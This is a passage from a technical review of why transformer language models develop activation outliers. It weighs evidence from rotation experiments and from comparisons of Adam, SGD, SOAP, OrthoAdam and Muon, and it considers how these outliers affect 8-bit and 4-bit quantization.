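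| Meta | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, every one in the same six coordinates. The outliers in each coordinate nearly always had the same sign. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of model size, the change was smooth. The jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters looks abrupt, but those two models come from different developers.

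The finished models depended heavily on these coordinates. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1 percent. Dettmers (2022), in *LLM int8 and emergent features*, a blog post with more speculative material, suggested that the outliers may help layers remove unwanted features. If one coordinate always holds a large value of known sign, any layer can multiply it by a suitable weight and use the product to push an unwanted feature below zero, where the next nonlinearity removes it. This works best if all layers use the same coordinate. According to Dettmers, about 60 percent of layers do so in models of 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all of them do at 6.7 billion.

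This account might explain why a model needs a large, nearly constant activation, but it doesn't explain why that activation sits in a single coordinate, since a random direction would work just as well. Ordinary coordinates in these models range from about −3.5 to 3.5, so if an activation of size 40 were spread over thousands of coordinates, nobody would have noticed it by inspecting them one by one.

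Conjecture's blog post *Basic facts about language models during training* (February 2023) contained an early suggestion that Adam was involved in producing activation outliers. In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, the largest residual activations grew quickly at the start of training, peaked and then slowly declined. The gradients had much milder tails than the activations, which suggested that the outliers accumulated over many steps rather than coming from a few extreme updates. Conjecture hypothesized that Adam's diagonal preconditioning interacts with LayerNorm to produce them. The post also considered that the outliers might come from numerical instability or serve a useful function, but its measurements could not distinguish between these explanations. About three weeks later, Elhage and colleagues published experiments that could distinguish between some of them.

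### Testing normalization and rounding error

Their baseline was a 200-million-parameter transformer of width 1,280. In a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 at least once. Dettmers and colleagues found only one or two outlier coordinates in models of roughly this size, but they counted only coordinates that were large in many layers and at many tokens, whereas here a single massive activation is enough for a coordinate to count.

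Massive activations have much less effect on the average per-token kurtosis. Here, a massive activation at the first token of every sequence would raise that average by at most about 1.25. Elhage and colleagues called the distribution they measured "wildly non-Gaussian". After they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, the Gaussian value, so the heavy tails depended on the coordinate axes.

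LayerNorm was an obvious suspect, since it is the one notable operation in a transformer's forward pass that depends on the coordinates. Earlier work on BERT, an older language model, had also blamed it for outliers. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with

xᵢ ← α xᵢ / RMS(x)

where RMS(x) is the root-mean-square size of the vector and α is a single learned number shared by all coordinates. This operation works identically in any rotated set of axes. The modified model performed as well as the baseline, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

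In similar tests by He and colleagues, the normalization layer without learned parameters gave the highest kurtosis. However, outliers shrank greatly when the researchers removed normalization and stabilized training by other means. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained this way kept kurtosis below about 20 on their measure and matched the standard model's perplexity of 13.9. Normalization seems to affect how large outliers become, even though its dependence on coordinates does not explain why they align with coordinates.

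Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated about another reason models align large features with coordinates, which was rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so adding 0.1 to 60 gives 60. A model might avoid losing small values this way by keeping large features in coordinates of their own.

If a trained model relied on this arrangement, rotating its residual stream should make its predictions worse. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. Because the model's normalization used a single scale, this would leave its outputs unchanged apart from rounding error. The rotations increased the loss on average, but by a tiny amount compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and by much less than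 changing the random seed at initialization did. The finished model therefore did not need the alignment for numerical accuracy, although rounding errors in the gradients could still have created it during training.

### Training with rotated layers

To test that possibility, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. In the shared-rotation model, every layer used the same rotation R:

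x ← x + RᵀB f(ARx)

The layer received Rx instead of x, and the model rotated the layer's output back before adding it to the stream. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write used a different rotation. Neither change affected which functions the network could represent.

| Model | Loss | Tails in the stream's coordinates | Tails in the layers' input coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
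| Ordinary | Baseline | Heavy | Heavy |
| Shared rotation | Same as baseline | None (kurtosis about 3) | Heavy, similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Same as baseline | None (kurtosis about 3) | Slight, mainly in early layers |

The shared-rotation model is an ordinary transformer when written in terms of z = Rx, the vector that a layer receives, and Adam trains it in the usual way apart from rounding. If the cause of the outliers does not depend on the coordinates in which the stream is stored, we would expect the same loss and the same outliers in z as in an ordinary transformer.

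The floating-point hypothesis allowed for such a dependence. If outliers arose from precision lost in adding up the layers' outputs, they should have appeared in the coordinates of x, where the addition took place. They appeared in z instead. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment comes from the computation inside the layers and considered this strong evidence against the hypothesis.

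*S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make activations easier to quantize, cites the rotation experiments somewhat loosely. It describes outliers as disappearing without loss of performance when the basis is rotated. In the shared-rotation model, they disappeared only from the stored stream and remained in the layers' inputs, which low-precision matrix multiplication has to round. The description fits the independent-rotations model better.

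With independent rotations, no single change of variables turns the model back into an ordinary one. In an ordinary transformer, if one layer writes a large value to coordinate 17, every later layer receives it in coordinate 17, and Adam can strengthen the weights that read it or add to it. With independent rotations, a value of 30 written along one layer's axis reaches the next layer spread over all 1,280 coordinates, at about 0.8 in each. Layers can no longer reinforce the same coordinate, and only slight tails remained in the tests. Elhage and colleagues inferred that a single layer has a small effect and that most of an outlier's size comes from many layers acting on the same axes. This would fit Dettmers's finding that outliers grow as more layers have them in the same coordinate, although that finding is only a correlation.

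The independent-rotations model also shows that a transformer can train well without coordinate outliers. Its loss differed slightly from the baseline early on, but the curves converged within about a billion tokens. This is compatible with the severe damage that Dettmers and colleagues caused by zeroing outlier coordinates, because zeroing removes something a finished model already uses, whereas a model trained with independent rotations never comes to depend on particular coordinates. The model might still have large activations along a direction that serves the same purpose, since a kurtosis of 3 would not reveal a direction spread over many coordinates. The result therefore leaves open whether transformers need large activations at all.

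The matching losses are compatible with the slowdowns that Zhang and colleagues later measured. Of their tests, the one closest to the independent-rotations model was harmless. It mixed only weights leading into the same neuron, so for a matrix that takes the residual stream as input, it mixed only residual coordinates.

### Adam as the remaining suspect

After these tests, Adam was the strongest remaining coordinate-dependent operation that Elhage and colleagues knew of. In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared along the axes of the stored weights, which are also the axes Adam favours. But they had not trained a model with any other optimizer. They attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally and said that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

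The tests also did not fully rule out rounding error. The shared rotation separates the axes of the stored stream from those of the layers, but the weights and gradients inside each layer keep their usual axes. Rounding errors in those gradients could in principle favour the same coordinates as Adam does. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely because, if precision mattered, they would have expected a model forced to use many unrelated bases to perform worse. They did not describe this argument as conclusive.

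Singh's experiments with rotated attention heads were not about outliers, but they indicate that rotation can affect training with Adam far more than rounding error does. After one step of Adam, the outputs of a rotated pair of transformers differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation, which imitated rounding error.

### The comparison with SGD

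In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus ran the missing comparison by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple English children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Models of about this size can write coherent stories when trained on TinyStories. The small scale made it practical to train with SGD until it reached the same loss as Adam, which took about 16 times as many steps.

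The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. The SGD result matches the symmetry argument's prediction that no coordinate is special.

The two models reached the same final loss, so loss cannot explain this difference. Dettmers and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity had more outliers. That relationship may hold among models trained in similar ways, but here the SGD model matched the Adam model's loss without any outliers.

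Training time is also a weak explanation. The SGD model trained for 16 times as many steps as the Adam model, so outliers had more time to grow. Its kurtosis curve stayed flat, which rules out outliers that appeared early and then faded, as the largest activations partly did in Conjecture's Pythia measurements. He and colleagues also compared the optimizers on a simple fully connected network that classified small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. There, SGD converged as fast as Adam and still gave lower kurtosis.

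The SGD result also makes the floating-point hypothesis much less plausible. The SGD model also used finite-precision arithmetic, and that alone did not align its activations with the coordinates. An interaction between rounding and Adam remains possible, but there is no experimental evidence for one.

Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive. For their own model this is largely justified, since replacing Adam with SGD removed the alignment at equal loss. Their evidence for transformers in general is weaker because it comes from one small architecture and one unusually simple dataset. Dettmers warned against generalizing from models below 6.7 billion parameters to larger ones, and both the 12-million- and 200-million-parameter models are far smaller than that. But Dettmers also found that outliers increase smoothly as perplexity falls, which suggests that small models can be informative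 about large ones.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of Adam is responsible, and Caples and Neuhaus list this question for future research. *From Attention to Activation* (2024), which includes its own SGD runs, attributes outliers to optimizers that keep running averages of the gradient, its square or both. Caples and Neuhaus used SGD with momentum, which also accumulates past gradients, so accumulation alone was not enough to produce outliers in their model. The division by √N̂ is a more likely cause, but replacing Adam with SGD removes both the separate scale for each parameter and any adjustment of the step size to the gradients. An optimizer that adapts its steps without favouring the stored coordinates can separate these two effects.

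## Training runs that change only the optimizer

Bobby He and colleagues trained transformers with SOAP, which runs Adam in axes that it computes from the gradients. In *From Attention to Activation*, Prannay Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in random axes, and trained transformers with it. Both optimizers reduced outliers greatly in some architectures and little or not at all in others.

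### Making Adam less adaptive

He et al. first varied Adam's own settings. Their standard test model, trained to predict computer code, had 6 layers, a width of 768 and about 130 million parameters. When they lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, kurtosis, calculated with their own pooled measure, fell in several architectures and training converged just as fast. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, lowering the rate from 0.001 to 0.0006 also reduced kurtosis without slowing convergence.

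They also raised ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. A large ε weakens Adam's per-parameter scaling. Suppose one parameter has gradients of about 10⁻⁶ and another about 10⁻⁴. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam divides each gradient by roughly its own size, so both parameters move by about one learning rate per step. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the first moves by about 0.01 learning rates and the second by about 0.5. If ε is much larger than all the gradients, the denominator is nearly the same for every parameter and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum.

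Kurtosis fell steadily as ε rose from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and values below 3 × 10⁻⁴ did not noticeably affect the speed of convergence. The architecture and data stayed the same, so the decline suggests that per-parameter scaling contributes to outliers. However, a larger ε also shortens the steps, as a lower learning rate does, so the test does not isolate the effect of per-parameter scaling.

The same change in ε can also affect models very differently. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower. In a model with 125 million parameters, it lowered kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6, and perplexity improved slightly. One possible reason is that larger models have smaller gradients per parameter. If the gradient of the whole model has length 1, a typical entry is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ with 125 million parameters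 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 7 billion. An ε of 10⁻⁵ is then a small correction in the smaller model but almost as large as a typical gradient entry in the larger one.

### Changing only the axes

SOAP allows a more direct test. Let M be the momentum matrix, and let Q_L and Q_R contain the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices L and R. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* gives the update as

Q_L Adam(Q_Lᵀ M Q_R) Q_Rᵀ

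where Adam(·) stands for Adam's entry-by-entry scaling. SOAP rotates the momentum into the new axes, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. If both eigenvector matrices are the identity, the formula gives exactly AdamW. Switching from AdamW to SOAP therefore keeps the running averages and the separate step sizes, and changes only the axes in which they operate.

He et al. trained their 130-million-parameter model with four optimizers: AdamW, AdaFactor, and a version of each that works in Shampoo's eigenvector axes (for AdamW, this version is called SOAP). AdaFactor is a variant of Adam that saves memory by storing only a simple approximation of the average squared gradients. Both rotated optimizers produced much lower kurtosis than their unrotated versions. The model's normalization layers had no learned parameters, so normalization gains cannot explain the difference.

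The result also held across different training lengths and batch sizes. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a billion tokens with several batch sizes, which changed the number of update steps. The rotated versions of both Adam and AdaFactor had lower kurtosis each time. Rotated AdaFactor closely resembles Shampoo but is a different algorithm, and a later study measured a high max-median ratio in models trained with Shampoo itself.

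The SOAP runs used 0.95 for both β₁ and β₂, while the paper's usual AdamW settings are 0.9 and 0.999. This difference is unlikely to matter much, because Adam also produced outliers with β₂ = 0.95 in a separate experiment. SOAP also reached a lower loss than AdamW in the same number of steps. If lower loss tends to come with more outliers, as Dettmers and colleagues found, this should have increased SOAP's outliers.

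### The Outlier Protected block

Outliers also depend strongly on the architecture. He et al. designed the Outlier Protected (OP) block, a transformer layer without the usual normalization. Removing normalization without a substitute makes training slow or unstable, so the OP block provides two of normalization's benefits by other means.

Normalization keeps each layer's contribution small relative to the residual stream. The OP block does this explicitly by multiplying the contribution by a factor below 1, with a smaller factor for deeper networks. Normalization also limits the attention scores, which can otherwise grow until each token attends to only one other token, a failure called entropy collapse. The OP block avoids this with QK-Norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors used to compute the scores.

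The researchers changed a standard 130-million-parameter model into the OP design in stages, using AdamW throughout. Peak kurtosis at the input to the second layer was about 132 in the standard model, 46 after they scaled down the layers' contributions, 13 after they also added QK-Norm, and about 4 in the full OP design. Changing the architecture can therefore reduce outliers about as much as changing the optimizer. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result for transformers redesigned for 8-bit arithmetic, which matched the baseline's loss but had lower kurtosis in some activations, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

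In their largest runs, He and colleagues always used AdamW and compared only architectures, apart from the change in ε at 7 billion parameters. They trained standard and OP models with 1.2 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens, and with 7 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and peaked below 10 in the OP model, at a similar loss. The abstract mentions the OP block, SOAP-like optimizers and "scales of up to 7B parameters" in a single sentence, but the largest models in the SOAP comparisons had only about 130 million parameters.

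### SOAP and 8-bit rounding in OPT-125m

He and colleagues also tested whether lower kurtosis made models easier to quantize. They trained versions of OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta, on about 12 billion tokens from books and Wikipedia, then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits. They used three architectures: the standard one, the OP block, and gated attention, an earlier design by Bondarenko and colleagues that makes it easier for an attention head to do nothing.

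The table gives most of the results. The default settings come from earlier work by Bondarenko and colleagues and include dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. The other rows have no dropout and a higher peak learning rate, 0.001 instead of 0.0004. Kurtosis is an average over layers. Lower perplexity is better.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | W8A8 perplexity |
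|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard | SOAP, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, default settings | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
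| Gated attention | SOAP, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| OP block | AdamW, default settings | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| OP block | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| OP block | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
| OP block | SOAP, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The fairest comparison is between SOAP and the AdamW run with the same architecture, learning rate and ε. In the standard architecture, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and W8A8 perplexity from 59.0 to 16.43. W8A8 quantization raised perplexity by 43.6 for the AdamW model but only 1.6 for the SOAP model. This is the paper's clearest evidence that changing only the optimizer can make a model easier to quantize.

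The abstract instead highlights a drop in W8A8 perplexity from 63.4 to 14.87, but that comparison changes the architecture, dropout, learning rate and optimizer together. Most of the drop comes from the architecture, since switching to the OP block with the default settings already lowers perplexity to 16.01. Removing dropout and raising the learning rate tended to increase kurtosis, so these changes partly hid the benefit of SOAP and the OP block.

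With gated attention, SOAP had no clear advantage over AdamW with a larger ε. Both reduced kurtosis from 28.8 to about 16. SOAP had slightly lower perplexity before rounding, but the AdamW model did slightly better after it. The effect of SOAP's axes is therefore smaller in an architecture where attention heads can easily do nothing.

Kurtosis also predicts rounding errors only roughly. In the standard architecture, raising ε lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, yet W8A8 perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2. Perplexities this high are unstable, and the last figure had a standard deviation of 87.5 when the quantization was repeated with different random calibration data. That standard deviation does not measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

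### How OrthoAdam works

SOAP's axes follow the gradients, so its benefits could come from those particular axes or simply from leaving the stored ones. OrthoAdam tests the second possibility with axes that have nothing to do with the task. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) for each parameter matrix and keeps it fixed. Each training step then works as follows:

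1. Compute the gradient g in the usual way.
2. Rotate it to get Qg.
3. Update Adam's two running averages using Qg in place of g, and correct both for starting at zero.
4. Divide the first average by the square root of the second plus ε, as in Adam.
5. Multiply the result by Qᵀ to return to the stored axes, and update the parameters with it.

The published OrthoAdam algorithm treats each set of parameters as one long vector, which, taken literally, would require a matrix Q with about 350 billion entries for a single 768 × 768 weight matrix. An appendix describes a much smaller Q for the layers' output matrices. It is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream, which is small enough to use easily. With OrthoAdam and a small change to attention, a 130-million-parameter model used about 3 percent more memory and trained 20 percent more slowly, while a 1.4-billion-parameter model did not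 slow down.

For matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, training with OrthoAdam is almost the same as the independent-rotations experiment of Elhage and colleagues. In that experiment, a layer computes ARx, where R is a fixed rotation. Each Adam update of A changes the product AR exactly as OrthoAdam with Q = R would change a single matrix used in place of AR. OrthoAdam applies the rotation in the optimizer instead of the model, so the trained model is an ordinary transformer.

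For any particular Q, OrthoAdam is not rotation-equivariant, because it favours the axes that Q defines. But if Q is equally likely to be any rotation, these axes have no systematic relation to the stored coordinates. Different weight matrices also have different axes, so the layers cannot reinforce a shared axis.

Kaul and colleagues also investigated how Adam produces outliers. In a 130-million-parameter model, outlier activations occurred in the coordinates with the largest weights in the matrices that write to them. The average squared gradients for these weights were unusually small. Since Adam divides by the square root of this average, they argue that it gives such weights disproportionately large updates. With OrthoAdam, each rotated gradient mixes many of the original ones, and the average squared gradients were much more uniform.

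The small gradients could be a consequence of the outliers as well as a cause. Normalization removes the length of a vector, so if one coordinate already dominates the vector, enlarging it further hardly changes the output, and the gradient for that coordinate is small. Adam would scale this gradient up, which could allow the coordinate to keep growing. The measurements of Kaul and colleagues fit both explanations, and both depend on Adam's separate scaling of each parameter.

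### Which part of Adam matters

Caples and Neuhaus did not establish which part of Adam causes outliers. Kaul and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on about 5 billion tokens of web text, using optimizers that contain different parts of Adam. RMSProp scales each parameter's update separately, as Adam does, but has no momentum, while SGD with momentum lacks the separate scaling.

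All the models in the table have normalization layers with a single learned scale instead of one gain per coordinate. They also use softmax-1, a modified attention function that lets a token's attention scores sum to less than 1, so a head can attend to nothing. Kurtosis here is the standard per-token kind, which is 3 for a Gaussian.

| Optimizer | Momentum | Separate scaling | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
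|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | In stored axes | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | No | In stored axes | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | None | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | No | None | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | Yes | In random axes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

Scaling each stored weight's update separately has by far the largest effect on kurtosis. The two optimizers that do this, Adam and RMSProp, produced high kurtosis, and the other three did not. Momentum alone had little effect, but kurtosis was twice as high with Adam as with RMSProp, so momentum may strengthen outliers that the scaling creates.

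These results support the conclusion that the running averages cause outliers only when Adam applies them in the axes in which the parameters are stored. OrthoAdam keeps both averages and still had a kurtosis of 3.0. The paper draws the broader conclusion that the averages themselves cause outliers.

Differences in perplexity do not explain the pattern. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, although Kaul and colleagues trained both SGD models 8 times longer to help them converge. OrthoAdam nearly matched Adam's perplexity after the same number of steps. The OrthoAdam comparison also isolates the effect of the axes better than the SGD tests, which changed the training speed and the adaptive step sizes as well.

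### The first token and the normalization gains

OrthoAdam produced such low kurtosis only when combined with both architectural changes. With single-scale normalization but ordinary softmax, its kurtosis was 323. With softmax-1 but a separate gain for each coordinate, it was 381, higher than Adam's 230 in the same setup.

Kaul and colleagues trained models for longer and measured the first token separately from the others, which helps explain the result with ordinary softmax. The table shows their 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models after about 42 billion tokens. The last column is the share of cases, counted over all attention heads, in which a token attended most to the first token.

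| Optimizer and attention | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens | First token most attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 53% |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42% |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 2% |

OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis at the other tokens by a factor of seven but left it very high at the first token. Softmax-1 alone had the opposite effect. The 60-million-parameter models showed the same pattern. OrthoAdam therefore acts mainly on outlier features, while the massive activations at the first token depend on how attention works. The kurtosis of 323 in the shorter run probably comes mostly from the first token too, but Kaul and colleagues published only one figure for all tokens in that run.

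Replacing the separate normalization gains with a single scale reduced kurtosis from 230 to 140 with Adam and from 381 to 3 with OrthoAdam. The theory allows for some effect because each gain belongs to one stored coordinate, but it does not predict one this large. With LayerNorm, which also has separate gains, kurtosis was 188 with OrthoAdam and 245 with Adam.

These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who measured a kurtosis of 5.1 in an OPT-125m model with ordinary softmax and LayerNorm, trained with SOAP. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups measured outliers. If a model of width 768 had activations of size 1 everywhere except for one value of 100 at the first of 512 tokens, the kurtosis at that token would be about 660, but the pooled kurtosis that He and colleagues used would be only about 1.5. The SOAP model could therefore still have had massive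 activations. SOAP's learned axes may also work better with normalization gains than random axes do, but neither group compared the two optimizers in the same model.

A further exception is a model of 130 million parameters with the architecture of Llama 2, a newer language model from Meta. The formatted results table in the conference version of *From Attention to Activation* confirms that OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference to it:

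| Optimizer and attention (Llama 2) | Perplexity | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

With ordinary softmax, the Adam and OrthoAdam models differ by at most 2 percent on every measure, including the largest activations and the share of attention on the first token. This is surprising because changing the optimizer should visibly change the model, even if it does not reduce outliers. The paper does not discuss the result. It could be a real exception or a mistake, such as a run that used Adam by accident. With softmax-1, OrthoAdam clearly reduced outliers in this architecture too.

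### The cost in perplexity

In nine pairs of runs that differ only in the optimizer, OrthoAdam had a higher perplexity than Adam in eight, by 0.1 to 0.5, and the same perplexity in one. Kaul and colleagues describe OrthoAdam as having no performance penalty, which is accurate when it is combined with softmax-1. That combination matched or slightly beat ordinary training at every model size, but softmax-1 also improved perplexity slightly by itself.

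OrthoAdam's slightly worse training is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that random rotations make Adam worse at training transformers. They measured much larger slowdowns when they mixed parameters from the whole model, whereas OrthoAdam rotates each set of parameters separately. SOAP, which uses learned axes instead of random ones, improved perplexity in all three OPT-125m architectures. Both optimizers could greatly reduce kurtosis even though only SOAP improved training, so the reduction in outliers is not just a side effect of better or worse training.

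### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Kaul and colleagues also rounded their models' weights to 4 bits after training, using zeropoint quantization, which spreads the available levels between the smallest and largest weight. The table compares ordinary training with training that uses both OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

| Model | Adam, before rounding | Adam, 4-bit weights | OrthoAdam and softmax-1, before rounding | OrthoAdam and softmax-1, 4-bit weights |
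|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60 million | 31.9 | 68.5 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| GPT-2, 130 million | 22.9 | 679.9 | 22.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 350 million | 16.4 | 118,507 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4 billion | 13.4 | 3,577.7 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, 130 million | 17.4 | 21.5 | 17.3 | 19.7 |

Rounding made all the ordinary GPT-2 models much worse, and the larger ones unusable, but did little harm to the modified ones. With the Llama 2 architecture, even the ordinary model remained usable, although its kurtosis was similar to the same-size ordinary GPT-2 model's (somewhat lower at the first token and somewhat higher at the others). Kurtosis is therefore a poor predictor of 4-bit performance across architectures.

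This test rounded only the weights and left the activations in higher precision, so outlier activations cannot have caused the damage directly. A more likely cause is the unusually large weights that produce them, which widen the range that the 16 rounding levels must cover. In a separate test with 8-bit weights and activations, the coarsest form of rounding raised the perplexity of the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model from 13.4 to 45.1, but raised the modified model's perplexity by only 0.1.

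Neither test separates the effect of OrthoAdam from that of softmax-1. The abstract's claim that kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 also combines the two effects. Those figures are for the first token, where softmax-1 matters most, in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. At the other tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0.

### Architecture, task and scale

The paired runs provide strong evidence that Adam's use of the stored axes causes outliers in small transformers. With the data and architecture held constant, replacing Adam with SOAP cut kurtosis 12-fold in the standard OPT-125m model, and replacing it with OrthoAdam cut kurtosis 47-fold in the most favourable GPT-2 model. But the effect depends heavily on the architecture. SOAP cut kurtosis less than twofold with gated attention, and OrthoAdam did worse than Adam with one common type of normalization.

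*S2D* cites He and colleagues among its evidence that outlier magnitudes are preventable artifacts of AdamW's preference for certain axes. Their experiments support the claim that the outliers are preventable, but not the claim that AdamW alone causes them, because the OP block kept outliers small even with AdamW. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and Adam's separate scaling of parameters. This explanation fits their results better, since changing either one alone greatly reduced kurtosis.

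The type of data also matters, as Adam increased outliers much less in image models than in language models. He et al. trained a vision transformer on images with AdamW and ordinary normalization. Its kurtosis peaked at about 20 and then fell sharply, whereas language models of similar size reached much higher values. In their simple image classifier without attention, kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers with Adam but fell during training with SGD.

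None of these experiments isolates the optimizer in a transformer with more than about 130 million parameters. This is a serious limitation because outliers grew with model size under Adam. In the GPT-2 models of Kaul and colleagues, kurtosis at tokens other than the first rose from 78 with 60 million parameters to 352 with 1.4 billion. To explain this, they model the activations as a vector of width D with one coordinate of size D and Gaussian entries of size 1 elsewhere. Its kurtosis is about D − 4, so a wider network can have a much higher kurtosis even with only one outlier.

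The optimizer may also matter in larger models. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Ahmadian and colleagues found in 2023 that outlier coordinates depend on the optimization conditions during pretraining and are not an inherent result of model size. This finding concerns training conditions in general. A direct test would require training a large model twice, changing only the optimizer, for long enough to resemble a production run. Neither He and colleagues nor Kaul and colleagues did this, and neither group tested Muon.

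## Muon at a trillion tokens, and the role of attention sinks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested Muon in a model about ten times as large as those in the earlier optimizer comparisons. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model with Adam and another with a Muon-based recipe, each on 1 trillion tokens. The Muon recipe prevented outliers throughout training, but it also changed the architecture in two places. In shorter runs, replacing Adam with Muon achieved little without those changes.

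### The parts of the recipe

Both models use the architecture of Meta's Llama models. Park and colleagues' recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP), combines Muon, a simpler normalization layer and an extra matrix next to the embeddings. Each part addresses a different way training can favour the stored coordinates.

Muon trains the internal weight matrices. Park and colleagues preferred it to Shampoo and SOAP for practical reasons. On their hardware, Muon processed 97.9 percent as many tokens per second as Adam, which is the "2% training overhead" in their abstract. Shampoo reached 75.5 percent, and the SOAP code took at least three hours to compile. Muon also uses a third less memory than Adam for weights and running averages.

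The normalization layer computes

SSNorm(x) = γ x / ‖x‖₂

where γ is a single learned number. It replaces the separate gains, which would otherwise still favour the stored axes. Park and colleagues first tried layers with no learned scale at all. One fixed scale made the activations too small early on and slowed training, while a larger one made training unstable later, so they let the model learn γ.

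The embedding projection is meant to prevent outliers from the embedding matrices, which Adam still trains. Orthogonalizing their updates would have reduced training speed by another 6 percent, and Jordan recommends Adam for them anyway. Park and colleagues therefore placed a learned square matrix P after the embedding matrix and a similar one before the output matrix. A token with embedding e enters the residual stream as Pe. P starts orthogonal, so it spreads any single large coordinate of e over the whole stream. In a model of width 2,048, a value of 30 becomes about 0.66 per coordinate. This resembles the shared rotation of Elhage and colleagues, which also separated Adam's preferred axes from the coordinates of the stream. After training, one can multiply P into the embedding matrix, so the finished model needs no extra layer.

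### What each part contributed

Park and colleagues compared six versions of the recipe in runs of 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 4-bit columns show results with weights, activations and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens all quantized to 4 bits. The last column shows results with a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that takes little compute, added inside the feed-forward layers.

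| Optimizer | Single-scale normalization | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | 4-bit perplexity | 4-bit perplexity with Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | No | No | 1575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Muon, including embeddings | No | No | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 | 24.8 |
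| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 | 22.3 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 | 34.1 |
| Muon, with Adam on embeddings (full OSP) | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

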